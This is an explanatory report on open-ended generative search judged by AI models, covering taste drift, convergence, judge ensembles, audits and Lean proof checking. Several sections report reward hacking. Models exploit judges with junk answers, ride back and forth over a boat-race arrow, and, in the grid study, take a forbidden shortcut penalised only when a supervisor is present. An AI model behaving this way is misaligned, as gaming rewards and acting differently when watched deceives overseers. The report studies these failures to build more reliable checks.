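$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

Here n is the number of answers, k is how many break the rules, r_max is the highest reward among those, and γ is how far below the average that answer must end up. Suppose three answers have rewards totaling 19, and the only one that breaks a rule has a reward of 8. With γ = 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 - 19)/2 = 4. This lowers the answer's reward to 4 and the average to 5, so training makes answers like it less common. A fixed penalty of 1 would have left it above the average.

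With the extra check, success on the verifiable instructions rose to 86.7%. On 200 writing tasks, people preferred the new model to the one trained on the writing judge alone in 45.5% of cases, and to one trained on a simple average of the two scores in 33.5%, with ties counted separately. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which is 45.5% plus half of the remaining cases, as if all of those were ties.

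The clearest success is on a narrower task, writing Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to do this, using a language model as the only judge. To prepare the judge, they had another model write bad greetings that were hard to detect, and a third suggest improvements whenever the judge made a mistake. Trained interns and employees then rated the small model's greetings for language, creativity, emotion, cultural fit and content. The table shows the share that passed.

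| Greetings | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Common occasions, before training | 56.0% | 57.6% |
| Common occasions, after training | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| Less common occasions, before training | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| Less common occasions, after training | 93.4% | 92.4% |

The judge was slightly stricter than people before training and slightly more lenient afterwards. A small amount of exploitation would produce this shift, but the shift was only two or three percentage points, while the human pass rate rose by almost 40 points. Much of that rise did not require a judge, since training the model on example greetings alone brought the human pass rates to 90.0% and 86.2%.

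The judge's reported precision and recall in a test on 2,000 greetings imply that it accepted about 27% of the bad ones. Some of these may have been good, since the researchers labelled greetings bad when users rarely clicked on them or copied them. Training may have gone well anyway because good greetings were easy to find. The judge already accepted more than half of the original model's greetings, and in Lyu and colleagues' experiments an accepted junk answer gained little when their judge accepted most of the other answers.

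Wei and colleagues also tried an ordinary reward model as the judge. Training from the original model did not converge, but training from the model that had already learned from examples produced a model that scored 94.6% and 91.2% in the human ratings. Jia and colleagues' ordinary judge also worked better with a generator already trained on examples. The ratings measured the quality of individual greetings, so a model that gave everyone much the same greeting for a given occasion could still have scored well.

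## Long runs: changing tastes and convergence on a few forms

A greeting that pleases people at one Spring Festival may bore them by the next. Tastes can change over months or years, which moves the acceptable region. Most of the experiments described so far were too short to show this, and they treated tastes as fixed. A long search can also get stuck producing the same few forms.

### Why styles change

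Colin Martindale's 1990 experiments failed to confirm Berlyne's hypothesis, but he had earlier used it to explain the history of art in *Aesthetic Evolution* (Martindale, 1986). His argument starts from habituation, the tendency of people to respond less to a poem or painting the more they meet others like it. An artist who repeats earlier work therefore loses the audience. Artists can't keep making pictures bigger or music louder, so they eventually have to supply more novelty and complexity.

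Within a style, they do this by combining ideas further and further apart, which takes looser and more dreamlike thinking. Eventually this stops working. Martindale's study of seventeenth-century English poetry suggested one reason, which he calls an evolutionary trap: very dreamlike thinking has fewer ideas to combine, so it produces less originality.

Artists then loosen the rules. Nineteenth-century French poets could use "like" only to join things that were alike in some way. Around 1900 they dropped this rule, and Paul Éluard could write that the earth is blue like an orange. It takes little effort to get from "blue" to "orange", so poems became less dreamlike for a while but were still surprising. Once poets had used up the easy combinations, the cycle began again.

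The theory therefore predicts that complexity will rise steadily, while dreamlike content will rise but drop whenever a new style arrives. Martindale later developed the theory in his book *The Clockwork Muse*. *The Muse and the Clockwork in the Clockwork Muse* (2015), a retrospective review, presents the theory as Darwinian, with the pleasure a work gives playing the part of sexual selection.

For the chair company, the theory implies that a judge trained on this year's ratings will slowly go out of date. Martindale predicts that living-room furniture will change faster than bedroom furniture, because more people see it.

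### Poems, paintings and tunes

To test the theory on poetry, Martindale sampled about 3,000 words from each of 109 British poets born between 1490 and 1949. A program combined seven measures, such as the share of words used only once and the variation in phrase length, into an index of complexity. The index rose in a nearly straight line. His published statistics imply that this line accounts for about 62% of the variation among the poets.

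He measured dreamlike content by counting words from a special dictionary. It rose over the centuries too, but with waves around the trend. If P is the distance from the trend in one 20-year period, the best-fitting equation was

$$P_t = -0.48\,P_{t-2}$$

If a period is 1 point above the trend, the period 40 years later should be 0.48 points below it, and the period 40 years after that should be 0.23 points above it. The equation explained 27% of the variation between periods.

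Fifty-one people without artistic training rated Italian paintings by 80 artists born between 1330 and 1729. They rated later paintings as more tense, active and complex, but a straight-line trend over time accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The complexity of classical music rose throughout the period studied in Britain and Germany, and for almost all of it in France. In Italy it rose and then fell. Martindale suggests that it fell because later Italian composers wrote operas for a wider public and so had less freedom to please one another.

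That explanation may be right, but it shows how easily the theory can accommodate an exception. The theory's predictions hold only if artists' independence and society's general level of arousal stay roughly constant, and these studies measured neither. The cycles are also open to doubt, because the theory doesn't predict how long a cycle should last, and Martindale chose a different equation for each art form after looking at about 20 periods of data.

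Martindale used a yearly chronicle of world events to check whether the English language itself had become more complex, and found no trend between 1770 and 1970. This is good evidence for the later poets, but it leaves out more than half of the period he studied.

An older objection to theories of this kind is that one generation's boredom shouldn't affect the next. Martindale replies that an audience changes gradually. A few members leave and a few join each day, and the newcomers have to catch up with everyone else.

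A bigger problem is that he failed to confirm Berlyne's curve himself four years later. But the theory depends on only part of the curve. If people tire of what they have seen too often, as the experiments pooled by Montoya and colleagues suggest for pictures, artists have a reason to change even if nobody dislikes extreme novelty. The curve mainly helps explain why the changes are gradual.

### Artists who are too novel for one another

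Rob Saunders and John Gero explored the theory with artificial societies of simulated artists. These were curious programs that made pictures, sent the interesting ones to each other, and gave credit to the makers of pictures that interested them. Each program's interest rose with novelty up to a point and then fell, and that point could differ between programs.

Programs with similar preferences formed cliques and gave most of their credit to one another. A program that preferred far more novelty than the rest got no credit, because its pictures were more novel than the others preferred.

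The hump-shaped reward from the comparison of search methods shows why. Suppose one program's reward peaks at a novelty of 0.3 and another's at 0.7. A picture with a novelty of 0.7 earns 0.76 from the second program but only 0.12 from the first. A picture with a novelty of 0.3 likewise earns only 0.12 from the second.

The simulation assumes these curves, and experiments on taste have not settled whether people have them. But a judge could create the same divisions. If all the ratings came from people who like a little novelty, the judge would reject chairs that another group of customers would love, and the search would never reveal that this group existed.

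### When the judge learns from its own decisions

The company can retrain the judge as tastes change, but it will mostly have ratings for the chairs it put on sale, which the judge selected.

Suppose ten people rate each new type of chair, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the passing score is 5. About 6% of the types with a true average of 6 will score below 5 by chance. The judge learns to reject them, so nobody rates them again and the mistake is permanent. Types with a true average of 4 also pass about 6% of the time, but those chairs go on sale, collect more ratings and soon fail. Over the years the judge corrects its false acceptances but not its false rejections, so the range of chairs it allows narrows.

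This is the better case, because people rate the chairs that the judge accepts. If the company skipped those ratings to save money and treated every accepted chair as a good example, the chairs the judge wrongly accepted would become training data. The puzzle search had a similar problem, because mislabelled puzzles served as examples for new ones.

The chairs can also change the people who rate them. Let t be the kind of chair people like best, on a scale from traditional to strange, and let each month's chairs be 0.5 units stranger than that. Suppose that seeing them moves people's taste a fifth of the way towards them:

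$$t_{k+1} = t_k + 0.2 \times 0.5 = t_k + 0.1$$

If customers accept any chair within 1 unit of their current favourite, they accept every chair the company ever sells. But by the seventh month, the chairs are 1.1 units from the original favourite, so customers would have rejected them at the start.

The search has drifted without any false acceptances. New ratings can't reveal the drift, because they come from people whose taste has changed along with the chairs. Having people rate the reference chairs again would show that taste had changed, but not why. To learn why, the company would need ratings from similar people who had never seen its products.

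A judge that is never retrained goes out of date. If taste moves 0.1 units a month, year-old ratings are off by 1.2 units, and people would now reject the chair the judge scores highest. But retraining is slow. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) describe changing a model's weights as the slowest of the feedback loops that can correct its behaviour, and point out that no training procedure can list in advance every situation the model will face.

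### Whose taste counts, and when?

If people change their minds because of what a system showed them, which of their opinions should the system try to satisfy? *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives this question a formal setting. The standard model of an AI agent that makes a series of decisions has one fixed reward function. The paper replaces it with a family of functions,

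$$R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where s_t is the situation, a_t is the action, s_{t+1} is the next situation and θ stands for what the person currently wants. The agent's actions can change θ, so the same event can get a high reward from a person today and a low one from the same person next year.

An invented example shows why this is difficult. A company's customers start out rating plain chairs 7 and strange chairs 3. After two months of seeing only strange chairs, they rate plain chairs 4 and strange chairs 9. The company plans ten months of sales and adds up the monthly ratings.

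| Whose opinion counts | Ten months of plain chairs | Ten months of strange chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Customers as they were at the start | 70 | 30 |
| Customers as they are each month | 70 | 78 |
| Customers as they are at the end | 70 | 90 |

A search that maximises monthly ratings will choose the strange chairs despite two bad months, because they change people's taste, even if nobody intended this. Rating chairs by people's original opinions prevents this, but also stops the company from ever selling a chair that people need time to appreciate.

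The paper compares eight definitions of what an aligned system should aim for. Each one either allows some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The paper also shows that existing alignment methods may encourage systems to influence people in questionable ways. These results suggest that no rating scheme will solve this problem by itself, but they are theoretical and don't predict how quickly a company's customers' tastes will change.

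### The stories that ended in weddings

Changing tastes make the acceptable region move. A search can have the opposite problem and settle on a few forms. In one of the best-known examples, OpenAI researchers accidentally trained a language model too hard on a reward model that scored how positive a text was. Whatever the prompt, the model's text ended up describing a wedding party. Usually the story led up to the wedding fairly naturally, but at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

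This probably happened because the reward depended only on how positive the text was, so the same ending was best for every prompt. If the model had been rewarded for answering the request, the best response would have been different for each prompt.

An anchor can hide this for a while. Suppose a wedding would naturally end one story in 1,000 and scores 1 point more than any other ending. Under an anchor of strength β, the best policy multiplies the odds of a wedding by exp(1/β). Weddings then end 0.3% of stories at β = 1, 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1. Someone who weakened the anchor in small steps might see slightly more cheerful stories at each step, and then suddenly find almost all of them ending in weddings.

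The anecdote can't show how often this happens. It's also hard to classify, because each wedding story might be pleasant enough to read, but somebody who asked for a ghost story would not accept it.

### Seven hundred runs and twelve kinds of picture

A search can converge even when it has no reward to maximise. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected two models in a loop. One drew a picture from a prompt, and the other's description of the picture became the next prompt. They ran this loop 700 times for 100 rounds each, varying the starting prompt and using seven randomness settings.

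Every run converged on generic pictures, and 12 motifs dominated, including stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". Other pairs of models produced the same pattern.

Longer runs made little difference. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) reports that when the researchers extended the loop to 1,000 rounds, most runs settled on a motif by about round 100 and kept it. In rare cases, a run switched to another motif after several hundred rounds.

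One plausible explanation is that each description leaves something out. If an unusual detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten rounds and a 0.5% chance of surviving 50. The picture model then tends to fill the gaps with things that were common in its training data.

Hintze and colleagues compare this to culture passing from person to person, which amplifies the biases that people share. But people don't always simplify what they pass on. In the older experiments that Martindale reviews, each person copied the previous person's drawing or retold a story. Some versions became simpler and others more complex. One early researcher reported that, most commonly, people exaggerated a few details.

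Another study seems to show much faster convergence. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) ran a similar loop starting from prompts or from photographs of faces showing different emotions. From the second round on, each picture generally had a cosine similarity above 0.75 to the previous one, though one set of pictures of happy people was a notable exception.

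However, similar neighbours don't prove that the loop has stopped moving. If each picture has a similarity of 0.75 to the last, the similarity between the first and third can be as low as

$$2 \times 0.75^2 - 1 = 0.125$$

Changes that look small from one round to the next could therefore add up to a large one. To show that a loop has settled, researchers need to compare pictures many rounds apart, or group the final pictures by motif as Hintze and colleagues did.

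### A social network for AI agents

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether a loop still settles when people can interrupt it. It studied Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents post. A human user sets up each agent and can change its instructions. The researchers collected about 13.5 million posts and comments from nearly five months and analysed 30,076 agents that posted regularly.

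They converted every post to an embedding and measured variety in two ways, using posts by people on Reddit for comparison. The distance between identical posts is 0, and the distance between unrelated posts by different Reddit users is about 0.89.

| Average distance within one week | Moltbook agents | Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| Between posts by the same author | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| From each post to the most similar posts by others | 0.32 | 0.50 |

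Over an agent's first four weeks, the distance between its own posts fell by 0.013 a week. Lai and colleagues call this semantic collapse, which is a rather strong term for a drop of about 0.04 between the first week and the fourth. The agents were already repetitive when they joined, and the gap between them and Reddit users is much larger, at 0.30.

Agents also became slightly more similar to one another, but this result is less certain. When the researchers compared agents of different ages in the same week, the difference was not statistically significant. Of the agents observed for at least four weeks, only 45% became more similar to the others, while 65% became less varied in their own posts.

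About 12.7% of agents did better, ranking in the top fifth on both measures. The researchers could follow 365 of these for at least four weeks, and 294 showed no significant decline in rank. This is weak evidence that they escaped the trend, because an agent can keep its rank while its variety falls if the other agents' variety falls too. A few weeks of data will also rarely produce a significant result for a single agent. Among all the agents observed that long, only 13% showed a significant fall in the variety of their own posts.

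### What the users did

Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 users and surveyed 53 to find out what might keep an agent varied. The surveyed users' agents all differed more than average from other agents, so the comparison covers only how varied each agent's own posts were.

When asked to pick the qualities by which they judged their agent, 69% of users with varied agents chose originality, compared with 39% of the other users (p = 0.046). Users in both groups often saw different agents making the same point, so noticing the repetition was not enough to produce a varied agent. One user whose agent ranked low in variety said he didn't much care what it wrote as long as it earned approval on the site.

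The two groups changed their agents' set-ups about equally often, but changed different things. Among users who had made a change, 39% of those with varied agents said they had altered the model settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 6% of the others. One user whose agent ranked near the top talked with it about many subjects, including books that had influenced him. "I gave my agent a library card", he said. Another had told his agent to write about affordable food, and widened the subject to finance when the agent became repetitive.

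The study can't show that these habits caused the variety, because the survey was small and an agent that happens to write interesting posts may make its user more interested in originality. But the pattern is consistent with the image loops, which received nothing new after the first prompt and all converged.

Variety may also reduce accuracy or usefulness. Only 52% of the users who valued originality also chose accuracy or usefulness, compared with 86% of those who did not. Users could choose only three qualities, so some such difference was likely. Lai and colleagues measured how different the posts were, but nobody rated whether they were true or worth reading.

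### Changing the subject

In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) tested whether a program could supply the new material instead of a person. The test used language models trained only to continue text. Each model started from one sentence and had to keep writing for 4,500 tokens. Without intervention, the models soon repeated themselves or started producing website footers and exam answer keys.

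The first remedy was a simple form of habituation. If a token had appeared m times in the last 512 tokens, the program divided its probability by 1.15^m, so a token that had appeared ten times became about a quarter as likely. This stopped the literal repetition. The second remedy was to insert the beginning of a new subject, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name", every few hundred tokens.

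Another language model then scored short stretches of the text from 0 to 10. Compared with habituation alone, changing the subject raised scores for surprise by 1.2 to 1.4 points and scores for connection (bringing distant ideas together in a way that makes sense) by 0.7 to 0.9.

The interruptions worked because they introduced a new subject. A paragraph break by itself had no detectable effect, and returning to the opening sentence was as bad as not interrupting at all. Deleting the earlier text from the model's memory did no harm. A more elaborate program that decided when to interrupt did no better than interrupting at fixed intervals.

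Ono Filho also found that the judge had rated repeated text as new in the first version of the study. The program cycled through the same four interruptions, and when one recurred, the model often copied what it had written after it the previous time. At some settings, 65% to 80% of the stretches that followed an interruption were mostly word-for-word repeats. The judge was given only the previous 600 tokens, so it scored many of these repeats as surprising new material, with especially high scores for connecting distant ideas.

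The chair company would have the same problem if its archive held only recent designs. A search could cycle through the same few hundred chairs forever, and each would get a high novelty score every time, as long as it had been dropped from the archive before the search returned to it.

The improvements were also local. Read from beginning to end, each interrupted text was a series of fresh starts that never developed into a coherent whole. On a packing problem where a program could check the answers, interruptions produced three to four times as many distinct, valid methods, but the best one was no better than without them. Changing the subject therefore seems to increase the variety of what a search produces, but not necessarily the quality.

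### Asking a model to explore

Telling a model to explore may have even less effect when its reward favours a bad habit. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to navigate small grids described in text. The models received a visible reward, while a hidden score recorded whether they behaved as intended.

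In one task, the short route to the goal crosses a forbidden square, but the model loses visible reward for this only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the short route. Çağatan and Zhao then added instructions to consider unexplored areas and to question whether the obvious move was the best one. The model explored more at first, but still settled on the short route once it had found it.

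Showing the model its last ten steps instead of its last two didn't help either. A small bonus for unpredictable choices also didn't help, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent.

Çağatan and Zhao describe this as a failure of exploration, because the models fix on the shortcut before they discover the safe route. That can't be the whole explanation, because the shortcut earns more when nobody is watching. The largest model's visible reward reached about 40, roughly the maximum, while its hidden score was only about 25. Even if a model had explored every route, its reward would have given it no incentive to give up the shortcut.

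A second task, a boat race, shows this more clearly. Models were supposed to complete laps but earned their reward by crossing arrows in the right direction, so they learned to step back and forth over one arrow. The two largest models ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. A much larger model that completed laps without any training on the task earned a hidden score of 48, but its visible reward was only slightly higher, at 24.

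Unlike these instructions, a novelty score would keep rewarding other routes after the model had found the shortcut. But it would not stop the model from using the shortcut unless something also penalised the shortcut.

### Three places to end up

These long runs ended in three kinds of state.

| End state | Main examples | What is missing from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable and varied | The most varied Moltbook agents | Nobody rated whether people would accept the posts |
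| Acceptable and dull | The image loops | The pictures look harmless, but the convergence results don't measure how much people like them |
| Unacceptable | The grid exploits and the uninterrupted texts | The settings were artificial, and the models mostly small |

The wedding stories fall between the last two, depending on whether the reader had asked for something else.

The evidence is firmest for unacceptable endings, because the grid tasks had a hidden score to compare with the visible one. The training runs in which Lyu and colleagues saw one kind of junk answer replace another also count as unacceptable endings. The results are most uniform for dull endings, which all 700 image loops reached. Varied endings are the rarest. On Moltbook, at most about one agent in eight reached one, and people were supplying those agents with new material. These figures don't show how often a commercial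 search would end in each state, because the researchers chose their settings partly to study these failures.

A stable, acceptable region should keep getting high fresh ratings, and the search should return to it after a small disturbance. The image loops probably come closest. They stayed in their motifs for hundreds of rounds at every level of randomness tested, and few people would object to motifs such as lighthouses. But a search that stays in the same motifs is no longer open-ended. The varied agents are closer to what the chair company wants, but evidence is missing on whether people would accept what they produce and whether the variety would last if their users stopped intervening.

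Habituation can shift the acceptable region, so even a search that stays in the dull state can end up outside it. Suppose people rate the first lighthouse 7, and each further month of lighthouses lowers the rating by 0.2. After 11 months the rating is 4.8, below the passing score of 5, although the pictures have not changed.

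## Measures that keep the judge reliable

Anchors and quantilizers limit the damage a mistaken judge can do. A company can also try to reduce the judge's mistakes or notice them sooner. The best-supported measures address different kinds of error, so the best choice depends on which errors occur in the search.

### Several unlike judges

Averaging the scores of several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested averaging on summaries and chatbot answers. They trained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, then turned each one into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed. The 25 reward models for each task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, which didn't show how much their errors differed. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the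 best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

Combining five judges worked better than relying on one, and it worked better still when each judge was pretrained separately, though this took much more compute. Even so, the search found weaknesses that all five shared. Models rewarded for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, models rewarded for good summaries wrote ones that were too long, and chatbots overused stock formats. All the judges for a task had learned from the same ratings, so any bias in those ratings could affect them all.

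Judges from different companies should be less alike. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

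Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On a second set of sentences, the best member was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the panel.

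People disagreed a lot on a third of Kohli's items, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable minority opinions. But the panel was worth only 2.0 judges on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) suggests checking more than the judges' brand names, because judges may also share errors if they share a base model, a prompt template or a history of preference training.

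Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why shared errors are so hard to remove. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all the judges share and a part u of its own. For J judges,

$$\text{Var(average error)} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{average disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

Adding judges shrinks only the second part of the error, u, and disagreement between judges can't be used to measure the first part, c. Suppose both parts follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 0.5 rating points for c and 1 point for u. If the search picks the best of 1,000 chairs, Afrin and Shihab's formula gives an upper limit on the winner's average overestimate of 4.2 points with one judge, 2.5 with five and 1.9 with 100. The first few extra judges therefore help far more than the rest.

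The judges' scores alone can't show how much error the judges share. If every judge overrates well-lit chairs by 2 points, their scores match those accurate judges would give if the chairs were 2 points better. Telling these cases apart takes evidence from outside the panel, such as human ratings.

### Asking people again

The company can't ask people about every chair, and asking only about those on which its judges disagree most would miss the errors the judges share. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which reward models trained on examples chosen by disagreement did no better than those trained on examples chosen at random.

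A random sample of the accepted chairs is a better place to start, because exploitation shows up there. Judges also seem to err towards acceptance. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges, and for the best three, 60% to 65% of the mistakes were wrong answers they accepted. But the company should also have people rate some rejected chairs, because otherwise nobody will find the good ones the judge rejected.

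Both kinds of check take more work as novelty grows. The earlier judge, for example, accepts 90% of good chairs and 5% of bad ones.

| Share of chairs people would accept | Accepted chairs to rate per good one found | Rejected chairs to rate per good one found |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 87 |
| 1% | 6.5 | 942 |

Even for very strange chairs, checking the ones the judge accepts remains practical, but random sampling is no longer a practical way to find the good ones it rejects.

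If 5% of the accepted chairs share a fault, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty chair. If only 1% do, the company needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

There is much less evidence on how often to ask people for ratings. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments with junk answers to mathematics problems, each pattern of junk earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it became much more frequent. Whole training runs took only about five hours, so monthly ratings would have come far too late. A company should probably schedule its checks by the number of candidates the search has accepted, with the first few close together.

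A language model can replace some of the human ratings, but perhaps not many. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, any method of correcting the judge's bias can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

### Auditing before the search starts

Fresh ratings find a weakness only after the search has begun to use it. The exposure score from Lyu and colleagues' experiments predicted which weakness training would exploit first, and a company can calculate it in an audit:

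1. List the kinds of bad output that might fool the judge.
2. Sample the generator and count how often it produces each kind. (Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 answers.)
3. Give the judge examples of each kind and count how many it accepts.
4. Multiply the two rates and rank the results.

The third step needs real examples of the generator's output, because acceptance rates for particular junk answers differed from the average for their type by up to 67 percentage points. The audits took about 12 of the project's 242 GPU hours. In the main runs, no pattern spread if the judge would initially reward it fewer than 1.92 times per training step. That threshold came from runs with four judges, and in eight of nine runs with three other judges, it correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur.

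Fixing the weakness at the top of the list can promote the next one, as happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked patterns that had won before. In one run, the pattern with the second-highest exposure took over, as they had predicted. In the other, the second pattern stayed rare and the third took over, because the judge accepted the second only 30% of the time, when it was already accepting 26% of all answers. A refined score allows for the judge's overall acceptance rate:

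$$p \times \frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Here p is the pattern's share of the output, f is how often the judge accepts the pattern, and q is how often it accepts answers in general. When q is 26%, the fraction is 0.09 if f is 30% and 0.98 if f is 69%. A repair can change these rates, so the company should repeat the audit after each one.

It's better to remove the cause of an error than to block one pattern. Pourcel and colleagues removed the cause by hiding the target skills from the model that described their puzzles.

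An audit covers only the weaknesses someone thought to list, and it can miss rare ones. Without the added junk, a sample of 4,000 answers from Lyu and colleagues' model would have contained 0.4 junk answers on average. Patterns that rare did not matter in their short training runs, but they might in an open-ended search, which runs longer and uses a novelty score that favours rare things.

### Drafting many and selecting separately

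A search for new hypotheses can fail by selecting claims that are surprising but false, or true but obvious. Yang and Shi found a procedure that reduced both problems, at least for one model, Anthropic's Sonnet. Sonnet first wrote 30 claims about neural networks. In a separate step, it kept the ten that best fitted this rule: Sonnet should think the claim at least 55% likely to be true but expect other models to give it less than a 50% chance.

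To measure whether the claims were both true and unexpected, Yang and Shi asked other language models to estimate the probability of every possible claim. They adjusted these estimates to match how often such claims were true, then scored each set of ten claims by

$$R = \sum_h (T_h - \pi_h)$$

T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the adjusted estimate. A true claim scores 0.7 if the other models gave it a probability of 30%, and 0.1 if they gave it 90%. A false claim's score is the negative of the probability they gave it.

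| How Sonnet's ten claims were chosen | R per run |
|---|---|
| Ten claims requested directly | 1.10 |
| Ten at random from the 30 | 1.32 |
| The ten likeliest to be true | 0.91 |
| The two-part rule | 2.87 |

The rule scored 1.77 higher than the direct request, and precision rose from 0.79 to 0.83. Most of the gain came from selection, since writing 30 claims and keeping a random ten helped little. The procedure used 17,500 tokens per run, compared with 5,200 for the direct request.

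Yang and Shi raise several doubts about their results. They noticed the procedure only after rescoring 19 evaluations, although it then succeeded in new runs. They confirmed it with only one generator and one table of results. When they applied the rule to claims written by GPT, it did better than picking the most likely claims on one table but not on the other.

The gain also depends on a few recurring claims. Without the ten claims that contributed most, it falls from 1.77 to 0.07. The largest contribution came from avoiding one false claim that missed the threshold for truth by 0.07 percentage points on one set of images. Allowing for the recurring claims widens the 90% interval for the gain from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. The gain is no longer statistically significant if Sonnet's own estimates replace those of the other models.

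It is also unclear why the procedure works, because Sonnet apparently did not follow the rule as written. When Yang and Shi asked it separately how likely the claims were, it rated only 27% of the claims it had kept as at least 55% likely, compared with 45% of those it had dropped.

A company that copies this method should track precision as well as R. On the network table, the procedure tuned to score well with a judge also raised R for two of the three generators, even though precision fell sharply.

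### Exact checks in mathematics

Yang and Shi could count true claims because a table contained the answers. Mathematics offers a more general exact check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language that dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean solves a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally check everything.

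That problem became much larger on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena, reports that around 45% of the papers came with Lean code. The three withdrawn papers did not, and Lean would catch a sign error that breaks a proof.

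Somebody still has to check that the code states the right theorem. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version that doesn't exclude 0 is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version but would not flag the statement as wrong. In other cases the code proves something true but less important. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results.

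Checking proofs has become much easier. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. Large projects still take effort. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's author needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to check it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support translating mathematics into Lean on a large scale, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

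Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem is interesting. It would accept proofs that 1 is less than 2, that 2 is less than 3, and so on forever. A search for theorems therefore still needs a judge of interest, and can exploit that judge's mistakes. But because Lean checks the proofs, those mistakes fill the archive with dull theorems instead of false ones.

In other subjects, a program can check only a few properties exactly. It can verify that a chair has the right dimensions, but not that anyone will like it.

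### Spending 3,000 ratings

Suppose a publisher runs an open-ended search for short stories, with a language model as the judge, and can afford 3,000 human ratings. Because readers disagree, three people rate each story, so the ratings cover 1,000 stories.

Exact checks should come first because they use no ratings. A program can enforce word limits and reject stories that copy long passages from the archive. Such a program would have caught the repeated text that Ono Filho's judge scored as new.

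The next 200 stories should go to an audit before the search begins. The publisher generates 4,000 drafts, sorts the suspicious ones into five kinds and has people read 40 of each. Invented results for three of the kinds might look like this:

| Kind of bad story | Number per 1,000 drafts | Share the judge accepts | Accepted per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies suddenly make peace at the end | 60 | 40% | 24 |
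| The plot stops halfway | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| The story praises its own writing | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |

The sudden endings are the most urgent problem, although the judge is far worse at spotting self-praise. The publisher should retrain the judge on the endings first and repeat the audit. It should also keep monitoring self-praise, because in Lyu and colleagues' runs the judge more often accepted the patterns that took over later.

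The publisher can use the same 200 stories to help choose a second judge, by checking which candidate's errors overlap least with the first judge's. At the correlation Kohli measured, two judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones and three to 1.7, so adding one or two is probably enough.

The largest share, 600 stories, should go to ten checks during the search, each on 60 randomly chosen accepted stories. If the publisher tolerates 5% bad stories, it could pause the search whenever readers reject eight or more of the 60. Each check would then have about a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 93% chance of catching a rise to 20% bad stories.

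The best use of the remaining 200 stories depends on how common good stories are. If people would accept half of what the generator writes, reading 200 rejected stories should turn up about 19 good ones, which can teach the judge what it is missing. If people would accept only one in ten, the same reading should turn up about two, and the publisher would do better to pay for three more checks on accepted stories.

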